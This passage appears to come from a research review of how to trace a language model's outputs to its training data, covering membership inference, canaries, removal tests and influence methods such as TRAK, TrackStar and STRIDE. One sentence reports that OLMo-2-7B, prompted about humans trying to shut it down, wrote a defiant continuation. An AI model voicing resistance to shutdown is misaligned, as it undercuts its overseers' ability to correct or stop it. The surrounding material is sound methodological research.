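This possibility complicates one of Mansour and Heckel's results. Their small classifier could hardly distinguish answers by GPT-4o from answers by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and was wrong 48.7% of the time on prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection. They suggest that DeepSeek may have fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. Such training can make models harder to tell apart. When they fine-tuned a third model, Qwen, on GPT-4o's answers, a stronger classifier's accuracy at distinguishing it from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. But other training data with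 a similar style could also have made GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 alike, and the stronger classifier still distinguished them with 70% accuracy. The result is a reason to investigate DeepSeek's training data, but it is far from enough to show what was in it.

Style can also come from the prompt. A model that never saw B's archive may still write one-sentence paragraphs about "bosses" if a user asks for a tabloid story, so Luo and colleagues' estimates depend on neutral prompts. When they used prompts for expository writing instead, the overlap fell from 94.5% to 22.7% for OLMo-1B but rose from 78.9% to 91.5% for another model, Amber-13B. The size and direction of the error are therefore hard to predict.

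Corpora that share documents cause a different problem. When Luo and colleagues listed C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, the overlap for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 fell from 95.1% to 42.4%. Correcting for the classifier's mistakes makes this problem worse. Suppose a classifier labels 52% of C4 texts and 48% of other Common Crawl texts as "C4". If the share of a model's output with that label rises from 50% to 51%, the corrected estimate of C4's share rises from 50% to 75%.

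Mansour and Heckel point out that two corpora can cause the same problem without sharing any documents if they contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. Suppose corpus X is 70% recipes and 30% sports reports, and corpus Y is the reverse. A classifier that can recognise only the kind of text does best by assigning every recipe to X. It will be right about 70% of all recipes but wrong about every recipe from Y.

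### Rewriting and the identity of the generating model

People also use style to identify which model wrote a text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a classifier on answers to three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. The classifier averaged 75.5% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models were rewriting text or combining sources, since those tasks leave less room for a model's own habits.

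In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (October 2026), Armstrong measured how much of this evidence remains after the text is rewritten. Seven language models had written passages about financial risk in response to similar prompts. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the right model for 98.7% of the original passages, compared with about 14% for guessing. Other language models then rewrote the passages, and the classifier's accuracy fell by very different amounts.

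| Rewriting method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.7% |
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% |
| Rewriting intended to evade detection | 46.9% |
| Rewriting in the register of company filings | 29.0% |

A neural classifier's performance fell even further in the last case, from 96.0% to 9.4%. A classifier that could abstain when unsure still named exactly one source, and the wrong one, for 40.8% of the passages after they had been put into the register of company filings. For the worst-affected model, the figure was 85.7%.

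Another of Armstrong's results suggests that much of the evidence was still in the text after rewriting, but the original classifier had not learned to use it. When the training data included examples of the same kinds of rewriting, a classifier based on short strings of characters was 99.3% to 99.8% accurate on rewritten text. When Armstrong left one kind of rewriting at a time out of the training data, accuracy on the missing kind averaged 95.7% and was never below 83.4%. Anybody using rewriting to test an attribution tool should therefore retrain the blind baseline on rewritten text. Otherwise the baseline will be too weak, and the tool will get credit for detecting provenance when it may only be better at recognising style.

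Armstrong also found that a classifier could separate the models' passages from human writing almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. But the human texts were paragraphs from company filings, and the models' passages were summaries. The classifier might have been detecting that difference, so the result is weak evidence about human and machine writing in general.

### Membership inference

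Membership inference tests only whether a particular text was in a model's training data, which may be what matters most to a publisher who suspects unauthorised use. The simplest method, or "attack", predicts that the text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Style can easily mislead this method. A model trained on B's archive would have a fairly low loss on B's held-back article on the bridge, because it has learned the house style.

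To evaluate an attack, researchers need *members*, which are texts from the training data, and *non-members*, which are not. Developers of large models rarely set aside a random sample of non-members, so researchers have often collected them afterwards. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight benchmarks built this way. On all eight, a simple method that did not use a model beat the best published attack.

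The benchmarks use two scores. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other score is the percentage of members a method finds when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% or 5% of non-members.

| Benchmark | Score | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
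| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

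Most of the problem came from dates. WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are about events after 2023. Das and colleagues identified 52.3% of members using only the latest date in each text. A classifier that counted words did better. For the arXiv papers, they guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

Collection methods caused the rest. The Gutenberg benchmark matches its books by publication date, but Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its site later, after changing the information at the top of each file, such as links that now ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, they still identified 16.6% of members. In LAION-MI, a translation program produced the non-members' captions, so certain foreign letters and special spaces appeared almost only in members'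 captions.

Despite these results, the attacks may still detect something about training. On three of the benchmarks the blind baseline won by less than one percentage point, or less than 0.01 in AUC. Das and colleagues argue that the benchmarks cannot show whether an attack uses information from the model, because an attack could get its score without using any.

Newer benchmarks have often repeated the mistake. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) found that a blind baseline reached an AUC of 0.999 on an updated version of WikiMIA, where the best attack reached 0.998. On WikiMIA-hard, the baseline scored only 0.577 and the best attack 0.640, so that attack may have detected something the baseline missed. Their baseline also did poorly on LAION-MI, where it used image features and found 1.1% of members. Das and colleagues had found 8.9% using the captions, so one blind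 baseline may succeed where another fails.

### What remains after matching

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark in which members (texts in the training data) and non-members are much harder to tell apart. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They took non-members from the same sources as the members and rejected any with 20% or more of their 13-token sequences in the training data. They then searched for a set of members with similar vocabulary to the non-members and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier that counted words, without using the model, scored within 0.02 of chance on all nine kinds of text.

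The best attack on this benchmark had an average AUC of 0.68. It compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, which partly corrects for text that any model would find predictable. Since the blind classifier scored about 0.50, most of the difference between the two scores is probably a real trace of training. The check could have been stricter, because counting words misses formatting. On C4 and FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel's word-count classifier reached 63.5%, while their language model reached 87.4%.

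The average also hides large differences between kinds of text. Among the attacks that worked reasonably well overall, the average AUC was 0.88 on a set of school maths problems but 0.50, no better than chance, on academic papers.

Shi and colleagues then chose new members at random, without matching them to the non-members. The attacks' scores changed by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the simple loss attack's score by 0.29 and lowered the compression attack's score by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

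Statistical corrections may sometimes help when matched texts are unavailable. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes training a classifier to estimate, from content alone, how likely each item is to be a member, then using these estimates to correct the attack's score. In a test on an image classifier, the corrected AUC was about 0.66, close to the 0.65 on properly matched data. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) proposes another correction, which estimates the scores that matched non-members would have received.

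### Proving that a model trained on a text

An attack that does well on a matched benchmark still may not prove that a model was trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a convincing accusation needs a known false positive rate, the probability of accusing a developer who had not trained on the text. Measuring this rate directly would require a *null sample*, a set of models trained in the same way but without the text. Outsiders don't have the training data for a commercial model, and retraining the model many times would be far too expensive.

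Some researchers use texts published after the developer finished collecting data as examples the model wasn't trained on, but these differ in date from the training texts, as in WikiMIA. Others compare texts from just before and just after that cutoff. This reduces the difference in date but covers only a short period, and the developer may have collected a given website's pages much earlier, in which case none of the texts from that site would be in the training data.

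Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts of it is more promising, but Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have picked "Leo Osborne". "Harry Potter" would still be more predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites but on none of the books. Similarly, if A's draft said that the bridge would close for six months and the published article said eight, the published version would probably be more predictable to a model trained only on B's retelling. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on A's article.

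Inserting random text avoids this problem. Before publishing an article, A could choose a nine-digit number at random and hide it in the page's code. Such a string is called a *canary*. Later, A ranks the model's loss on the real number among its losses on many other numbers. If the model never trained on the canary, every candidate was equally likely to be the one A chose. The false positive rate for finding the real number among the lowest k of N losses is therefore at most

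k / N.

If the real number ranks in the lowest 10 out of 10,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. This calculation works without retraining the model or knowing what else was in its training data, but it assumes that the canary had no influence on other pages. The canary should therefore carry no meaning and stay where readers are unlikely to notice it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues also recommend watermarks. A publisher uses a random seed to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them, which in effect gives the archive an artificial style. Because the publisher chose that style at random, finding it in a model's output is much stronger evidence than finding "bosses", which any tabloid might use. The researchers' third recommendation is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

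Random choices made during training can serve the same purpose. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether someone else's model or text derives from a developer's model. If the developer shuffled the training data, every order was equally likely, so comparing the real order with random alternatives gives an exact false positive rate.

Canaries and watermarks only help publishers who insert them before a developer collects the data. Developers may also remove them, deliberately or while cleaning the text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that influence the topics a model raises, and reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing. But a canary shows only that the marked text was in the training data, and that text could have come from a copy on another site.

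## Retraining without the named source

The direct way to test whether an output depended on a particular text is to leave that text out, train the model again and see whether the output changes. A canary can prove only that the developer trained on the text. Retraining is expensive, and the results are easy to misread because two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing text.

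### How to run a removal test

Suppose an attribution method has ranked every document in a corpus by its importance to the model's answer about the harbour bridge. A removal test then takes five steps.

1. Fix the behaviour to measure before seeing any results. Mentioning the cracks and calling the officials "bosses" are different behaviours, and they may depend on different documents.
2. Remove the top-ranked documents, for instance the top 5%.
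3. Train a new model on the rest, with the same random seed and the same number of training steps as the original. Repeat this with several seeds.
4. Do the same after removing equally many random documents, equally many bottom-ranked documents, and a matched control, which is a set of the same size and similar style that the investigator chooses without using the method's scores.
5. Compare the effects.

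Bouadi and colleagues define the removal effect of a set S as

τ(S) = average over seeds of [B(model trained on everything) − B(model trained without S)],

where B is the measured behaviour and the two models in each pair share a seed. A positive effect means that the behaviour is weaker without S.

Removing random data shows how much damage losing any data would do, and removing the bottom-ranked data shows whether low rankings are meaningful. The matched control tests whether the method detects only style. If removing B's bridge article weakens the answer no more than removing B's article on a tunnel closure, the method has found only the right kind of document.

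The number of training steps should stay equal because a model that makes a fixed number of passes over a smaller corpus also gets less training. But keeping it equal after removing 5% of the corpus means the model sees each remaining document about 5% more often. The leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* avoided this by leaving a gap where the omitted example had been, so one batch shrank from eight examples to seven and all later batches stayed the same.

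Bouadi and colleagues stress that a removal effect is specific to the training procedure and could change with the optimizer, the training budget or the starting parameters. It is also an average over seeds, while someone disputing an output usually cares about one model.

### When either newspaper is enough

Suppose the developer of the bridge model runs the test and measures the probability that the model mentions the cracks. These numbers are invented.

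| Bridge articles in the corpus | Probability of mentioning the cracks | Removal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's and B's | 0.62 | – |
| A's only | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| B's only | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Removing both articles eliminates nearly all of the model's ability to answer, but removing only one at a time makes each seem unimportant. The two single effects add up to 0.05, less than a tenth of the joint effect.

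Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, write this kind of redundancy as a formula. Let z be 1 if a source is in the corpus and 0 if it isn't. If either of two sources is enough, the outcome is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, which equals 1 when at least one is present. The invented probabilities fit a similar formula exactly:

0.08 + 0.52 z_A + 0.51 z_B − 0.49 z_A z_B.

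The last term is the overlap between the articles. Most attribution methods can't represent it because they give each document one fixed score and add up the scores.

Heidari and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small models on chains of simple operations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. They divided the training data into 24 groups, some of which taught the same operation. They trained models on 1,024 combinations of these groups, fitted several formulas to the results, and used each formula to predict the effect of removing all the groups that taught one required operation. Predictions from fixed scores had a typical error of 2.74, compared with 1.40 for the best formula that included interactions between groups.

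Adding interactions did not always help. One of the other formulas predicted the results of unseen combinations much better than fixed scores, with an error of 0.27 against 0.67 on a normalised scale. But its error on the joint removals was 6.29, more than twice that of the fixed scores. A formula can therefore do well on random combinations of data and badly on the deliberate removals at issue in an attribution dispute.

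An investigator should therefore remove documents both individually and in groups, and should look for every other document that states the same fact. The length of the list also matters. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that picking the top-ranked examples one by one ignores interactions and leads to redundant selections. That redundancy can be useful in a removal test, because removing both newspapers would produce the effect of 0.54, while removing only one would produce almost nothing.

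### What a null result can rule out

The small effects of the single removals might be real, but differences between seeds could easily hide them. Every null result therefore needs a detection limit, the smallest effect the experiment would probably have found. By a common convention, this is the effect that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time.

With eight pairs of runs, the limit is about 1.16 times the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If that standard deviation were 0.05 in the bridge experiment, the limit would be about 0.06, and the test would usually miss effects of 0.02 and 0.03. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 50 pairs. So even if the eight-pair experiment found no significant effect from removing B's article, that would be poor evidence that the article had no effect.

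In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single passage. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, using the same eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person whom the corpus mentions four times, a similar passage about an invented person, or random keyboard characters. In the fourth, they changed nothing. Runs with the same seed had identical parameters up to that step.

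To isolate the passage's effect, they compared models that had seen it with models that had seen the other piece of prose in the same place. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen the passage predicted it better, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 nats for the real one. A difference of 0.04 nats, a unit of loss, corresponds to about 4% more probability per token. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds in both cases. By the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009 nats, neither distinguishable from zero.

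The null result for the invented person is more informative than the one for the real person. For the invented person, the detection limit at the end was 0.025 nats, so the experiment would probably have detected the effect of 0.039 nats if it had lasted. For the real person, the limit was 0.079 nats, so an effect as large as the early one could have persisted without being detected.

The choice of control also mattered. If Speck and Shepard had compared the altered runs only with the untouched ones, the largest difference at the end would have been 0.052 nats, on a passage the altered models had never seen. They attribute this to drift that all the altered runs shared. How far a document moves the parameters is also a poor measure of what the model learned from it. The final distance between an altered model and its untouched twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different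 seeds, and random characters moved the parameters about as far as prose did.

The experiment covered one small model, one pair of prose passages and a single early exposure. Documents that appear later in training, or many times, may leave lasting effects. But the result is a reason to check which checkpoint an influence score was computed from, because a score that is accurate for an early checkpoint could be wrong for the finished model.

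### Scoring a method over many subsets

Removing the top-ranked documents tests only the top of a ranking. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader measure, the linear datamodeling score. It builds on *Datamodels* (2022), which trains models on many random subsets of a dataset and fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output from which examples its subset contains.

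1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of the data each.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the answer.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the documents it contains. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured results. It is 1 if they put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

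The final score is an average over many outputs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 outputs per experiment.

Because this measure compares predictions with retrained models, it is much better evidence of dependence than a list of plausible-looking documents. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. Random halves of the corpus would contain both bridge articles, only A's, only B's or neither about equally often. One method might score A's article 0.03 and B's 0.02, while another scores them 0.275 and 0.265. If nothing else in the corpus mattered, both methods would rank the four cases correctly and get a perfect score. Yet the first would predict that removing both articles has an effect of 0.05, while the second would predict the true figure, 0.54. The second would still be badly wrong about single removals,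 predicting effects of about 0.27.

Widely repeated facts are also hard to exclude by random sampling. If ten documents state a fact independently, a random half of the corpus lacks all ten only about once in 1,024 draws. If an experiment trained one model on each of 100 such subsets, every model would probably have a chance to learn the fact.

Seed noise also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that for an ordinary correlation

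measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the variance caused by seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of data. Rank correlations shrink in much the same way. They estimated λ at 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, 0.19 for a fine-tuned BERT model and 0.39 for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

With these estimates, a method whose true score was 0.50 would get about 0.24 on the image classifier with one seed per subset, and 0.39 with five. On GPT-2, it would get 0.42 with one seed and 0.48 with five. Training on more subsets does not remove this bias. Vary and colleagues instead estimated the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and corrected for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. Without such a correction, a low score may reflect noise in the training runs as much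 as the quality of the attribution method, and scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

### Synthetic tasks with known origins

The tabular study by Bouadi and colleagues used 5,000 synthetic tasks of known origin. It is valuable because it checks both origins and removal effects on the same data. The team tested the models on 22 real datasets and measured performance by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

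Removing the 5% of tasks that an influence function ranked highest lowered the average by 0.013. Four random removals lowered it by a mean of 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Removing the bottom-ranked 5% raised it by 0.003.

The order is what one would hope for, but there are only four controls, and the study gives no spread for the top-ranked removal. If that removal were a single run with the same spread as the random ones, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The result at 10% adds some support, although removing twice as many tasks did no more damage.

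| Method | Effect of removing its top 10% | Difference from random removal | Shortcut tasks in its top 5%, relative to the base rate | Effect of removing its top shortcut tasks, minus that of random shortcut tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function | 0.012 | +0.008 | 1.60× | +0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.005 | +0.002 | 1.81× | +0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.004 | +0.001 | 1.10× | +0.008 |
| Representation similarity | −0.002 | −0.005 | 1.00× | −0.002 |

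Representation similarity did worse than random removal. The model performed slightly better without the tasks that most resembled the test data in its internal representations, which is a clear failure for a resemblance score. But the method also failed to identify the right origin, since its top tasks contained shortcuts at exactly the base rate, so it isn't an example of a method that identifies the origin and misses dependence.

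TracIn is the better example because it has a higher share of shortcut tasks and a smaller removal effect. The last column is also the closest the study comes to a matched control. Every task removed in that comparison contained a shortcut, so a method could not do well just by recognising shortcuts. Bouadi and colleagues report mixed or inconclusive results from similar comparisons for other kinds of task.

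Some of the study's figures disagree with each other. The abstract gives effects of 0.043 for the influence function's shortcut tasks and 0.016 for the random ones, a gap of 0.027, but the results table gives the gap as 0.030. The introduction puts the stability of the influence rankings across runs at 0.82 for single tasks and 0.86 for kinds of task, while the table has 0.85 and 0.91. These discrepancies don't change the order of the methods, but they make the influence function's lead over TracIn on shortcut tasks look fragile, since the lead is 0.007 with the table's figure and 0.004 with the abstract's.

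### Removing the documents that state a fact

Park and colleagues ran a removal test on a language model with about 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on short abstracts and studied facts it could recall only afterward. The dataset's annotations listed the abstracts that state each fact. BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding them, scoring 0.77 against 0.42 on a scale where 1 means such an abstract always ranks first.

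The removals gave the opposite order. Averaged over 50 questions and eight models, accuracy on the facts fell by 34% when the researchers removed the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest, by 10% when they removed those BM25 ranked highest, and by 12% when they removed the annotated sources.

Surprisingly, a model retrained without the annotated sources of a fact could still usually answer correctly. Park and colleagues suggest that the annotations may contain errors, though they doubt that errors explain everything. The model might also infer the fact by combining others, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it might learn from grammar, since an abstract that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help it call a person from Korea "Korean".

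The grammar explanation makes style harder to separate from dependence. The answer about Korea may depend on the Bulgarian abstract even though the abstract doesn't support it and resembles it mainly in form. So attributing an output to a document that shares only its pattern of wording is not always a mistake.

Park and colleagues compared only these three removals and had no matched control. The 34% therefore shows that TRAK's choices mattered more than the other two sets, but not whether they mattered more than other abstracts of the same kind. Park and colleagues found a similar gap when they retrained a model that matches pictures to captions. Removing TRAK's choices did about three times as much damage as removing the most similar examples.

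### Training for one more step

Repeated retraining is infeasible for most large models. Chang and colleagues instead used the tail-patch test on their model with eight billion parameters. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single candidate passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They did this for the top ten candidates for each of 5,415 facts and averaged the results.

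In the first experiment, the candidates were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with annotations showing which of them state each fact.

| Source of the candidates | Success at ranking a fact-stating sentence first (maximum 1) | Rise in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
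| Annotated true sources | – | 0.52% |

BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability more than twice as much, and more than the annotated true sources did. When the two methods chose from all 365 million passages in C4, the model's training data, BM25 was again far better at finding passages that state the fact. TrackStar's choices still raised the probability more, by 2.11% compared with 0.83% for BM25's.

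An attribution method can score much higher on a small test than on a large one. In Chang and colleagues' replication, TRAK scored 0.401 when it had to pick a source from about 300 candidates per question, close to Park and colleagues' result, but 0.001 when it had to search all the sentences.

Many of TrackStar's top passages seem to have raised the probability through loose associations. The top passage for the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, and the one for a Dutch poet's native language said that he was born in Amsterdam. For facts of moderate frequency, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names involved. Some were noise, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for the city where Cadillac began. As models grew and trained for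 longer, the top passages stated the fact more often, which suggests that more capable models rely less on loose associations.

A gain from one extra training step does not prove that the model depended on the passage before, because the gain, like an influence score, can be high for a passage the model has never seen. In the first experiment, the candidates came from Wikipedia and the training data was C4, so a sentence could get a high score whether or not C4 contained it.

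The test can also miss a real source. If the model learned a fact thoroughly from A's article, another step on that article may add little, while an unfamiliar article might add more. This could partly explain why the annotated sources scored below TrackStar's choices. A gain right after a step is also weak evidence of a lasting gain, since Speck and Shepard found that the gain from one of their passages had faded by the end of training.

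The tail-patch test should also favour gradient-based methods, because the change after one small training step depends approximately on the dot product of the passage's gradient and the answer's gradient, which is close to what these methods calculate. Even so, on C4, training on passages chosen by a method close to the plain dot product raised the answer's probability by only 0.04%, well below the increase for BM25.

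### Training on the output instead

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure. They make two copies of the finished model and train each for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then rank all the training texts by how much the two copies' losses differ on each. The method, called DABGO, assumes that the texts with the most influence on an output are also the ones that training on the output would affect most. The influence-function formula has this symmetry, because swapping the output and the training text leaves the score unchanged.

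Berdoz and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books from Project Gutenberg. Their version of the tail-patch test trains on several top-ranked texts in one step and measures

|new probability of the output − old probability| / old probability.

For the Gutenberg model, DABGO's top 20 texts changed the probability by 471% on average, compared with 259% for Gecko, 104% for BM25 and 43% for random texts. On Wikipedia, BM25 did better than DABGO when each method could choose only one text (159% against 134%).

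Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change. A text that halves the output's probability scores 50%, the same as a text that raises it by half. A high score therefore shows that the output is sensitive to the text, but not that the text made the output likely. The figure for random Gutenberg texts also shows that this model's outputs shift easily after a step on almost any book.

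To check the scores, the researchers retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 texts that each method chose for a few outputs. There were four outputs according to the paper's text, but four sentences from five queries according to a caption. Removing DABGO's choices raised the model's loss on those outputs more than removing those of BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This is evidence that the outputs depended on the texts DABGO chose, although it comes from very few cases.

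The check can't show whether DABGO found particular passages or only the right author. For example, the researchers prompted the model with a sentence from Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*, and it continued with a confused battlefield story. DABGO's top text was a battle scene from the same novel, but so was the top text from Gecko, which never used the model. Removing the same number of other passages by Roe, chosen without the scores, would have been a useful control.

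### Working back from groups of documents

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of individual training examples from the effects of whole subsets. This is like finding a few heavy coins among thousands by weighing random handfuls. Each coin produces its own pattern of heavy and light handfuls, so if only a few coins are heavy, they can be found with far fewer weighings than there are coins. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples.

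Measuring the subset effects directly would require 1,000 training runs, so Dagli and colleagues imitate those runs. For each subset, they train a small add-on that adjusts the frozen model's outputs. The training rewards better predictions on the subset's texts, unchanged predictions on other texts, and effects that add up across subsets. They then measure how each add-on changes the loss on a new output and solve for a short list of examples that would explain the changes.

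The introduction describes the add-ons as fitted to measured responses from retraining, but the method description says they need no retrained models, and the training objective uses only the texts. The add-ons therefore imitate what the model could learn from a subset, which is not the same as what it would have lacked without that subset. The requirement that effects be additive also rules out redundancy like that of the two newspapers.

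Dagli and colleagues tested the results with retrained models. With 256 subsets, STRIDE's linear datamodeling scores were between 0.158 and 0.179 for models of four sizes. For the model with 897 million parameters, STRIDE scored 0.160. AirRep, a text encoder trained for attribution, scored 0.144, and LoGRA, a gradient-based method, scored 0.114. GTE, an ordinary text embedding that does not use the model at all, scored 0.103. Seed noise may have lowered all these scores, but GTE still scored nearly as high as LoGRA and only about 0.06 below STRIDE.

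Individual results need the same caution. When the researchers prompted OLMo-2-7B with the beginning of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, it wrote a defiant continuation. STRIDE ranked advice to federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown as the top source for that continuation. Nobody retrained the model without that document, and a search for the word "shutdown" might have found it too.

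A further experiment suggests an easy way to detect this kind of matching. Dagli and colleagues added benchmark maths problems to the training data of a small model, which memorised some of them. AirRep found the added copy for 89.8% of the memorised problems and 94.2% of the rest. It was no better at finding the copies that had changed what the model could do, so it evidently relied on the identical wording.

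## Removing a fact or a grammatical form from the corpus

Researchers can test an attribution method by starting from a fact or grammatical form that a model has learned, rather than from the documents the method ranks highly. They delete every sentence the model could have learned it from and train a second model on the rest. If the second model doesn't learn it, the first model probably needed some of the deleted sentences, and a good attribution method should identify them. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence methods and BM25 this way. Neither dependence on particular sentences alone nor style alone explains their results very well.

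### Isolate, verify, recover

The design has three steps.

1. *Isolate.* Choose a property, such as a grammatical form, and use a filter to split the corpus into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. *Verify.* Train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. *Recover.* Apply the attribution method to the first model on those questions, and count how many of the top-ranked sentences come from the set that the filter found.

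This works only if the property appears in particular sentences that a filter can find. If a model can infer the property from other material, the second model will learn it anyway, and few questions will be left to study.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. The largest had 356 million parameters. They studied four grammatical forms, removing one at a time.

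| Form | Correct sentence | Altered sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. |
| Negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question) | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. |
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars. | There are all cars. |
| Word order in wh-questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |

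They also studied facts from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, the model ranks an average of about 32 candidate answers, and it gets credit only if it ranks the right one first for all three phrasings of the question. Few of these facts appeared in the openly licensed text, so the researchers trained another model on English Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences.

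For each such fact that the model had learned, the filter deleted every sentence mentioning both entities. It also deleted sentences mentioning only one of them, unless that entity was very common. Deleting every mention of France, for example, would have removed a large part of the corpus and changed the model in many other ways.

### Comparing a correct and an altered sentence

The influence score for "The boy hurt himself" reflects everything that makes the sentence likely, including short sentences, boys and injuries. To focus on the pronoun, Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence z twice and took the difference:

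contrast(z) = influence(z, correct sentence) − influence(z, altered sentence).

Both test sentences have the same length, register and topic, so those features contribute about equally to the two scores and mostly cancel.

The same method would work on the newspapers. Suppose the model's answer is "Bosses shut the bridge because of cracks", and the altered version replaces "cracks" with "floods". The scores in this example are invented.

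| Training article | Score for "cracks" | Score for "floods" | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabloid B on a tunnel closure | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Newspaper A on the bridge | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| A magazine on cracks in a dam | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The tabloid's article on the wrong closure ranks first by the first column and last by the contrast. But the contrast gives nearly the same score to A's article and the one about the dam, because both make "cracks" more likely than "floods".

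To use this method, an investigator has to work out which answer is correct and write a suitable wrong one. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the wrong answer wasn't always necessary. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, "there" sentences and question word order, but it was not enough for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### What the influence methods found

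The table gives results for the models trained on the most data. Precision is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that come from the filtered set, averaged over the questions that passed the verification step.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Questions kept | Precision of the best influence method | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% | lower |
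| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% | lower |
| Word order in wh-questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% | about the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% | lower |

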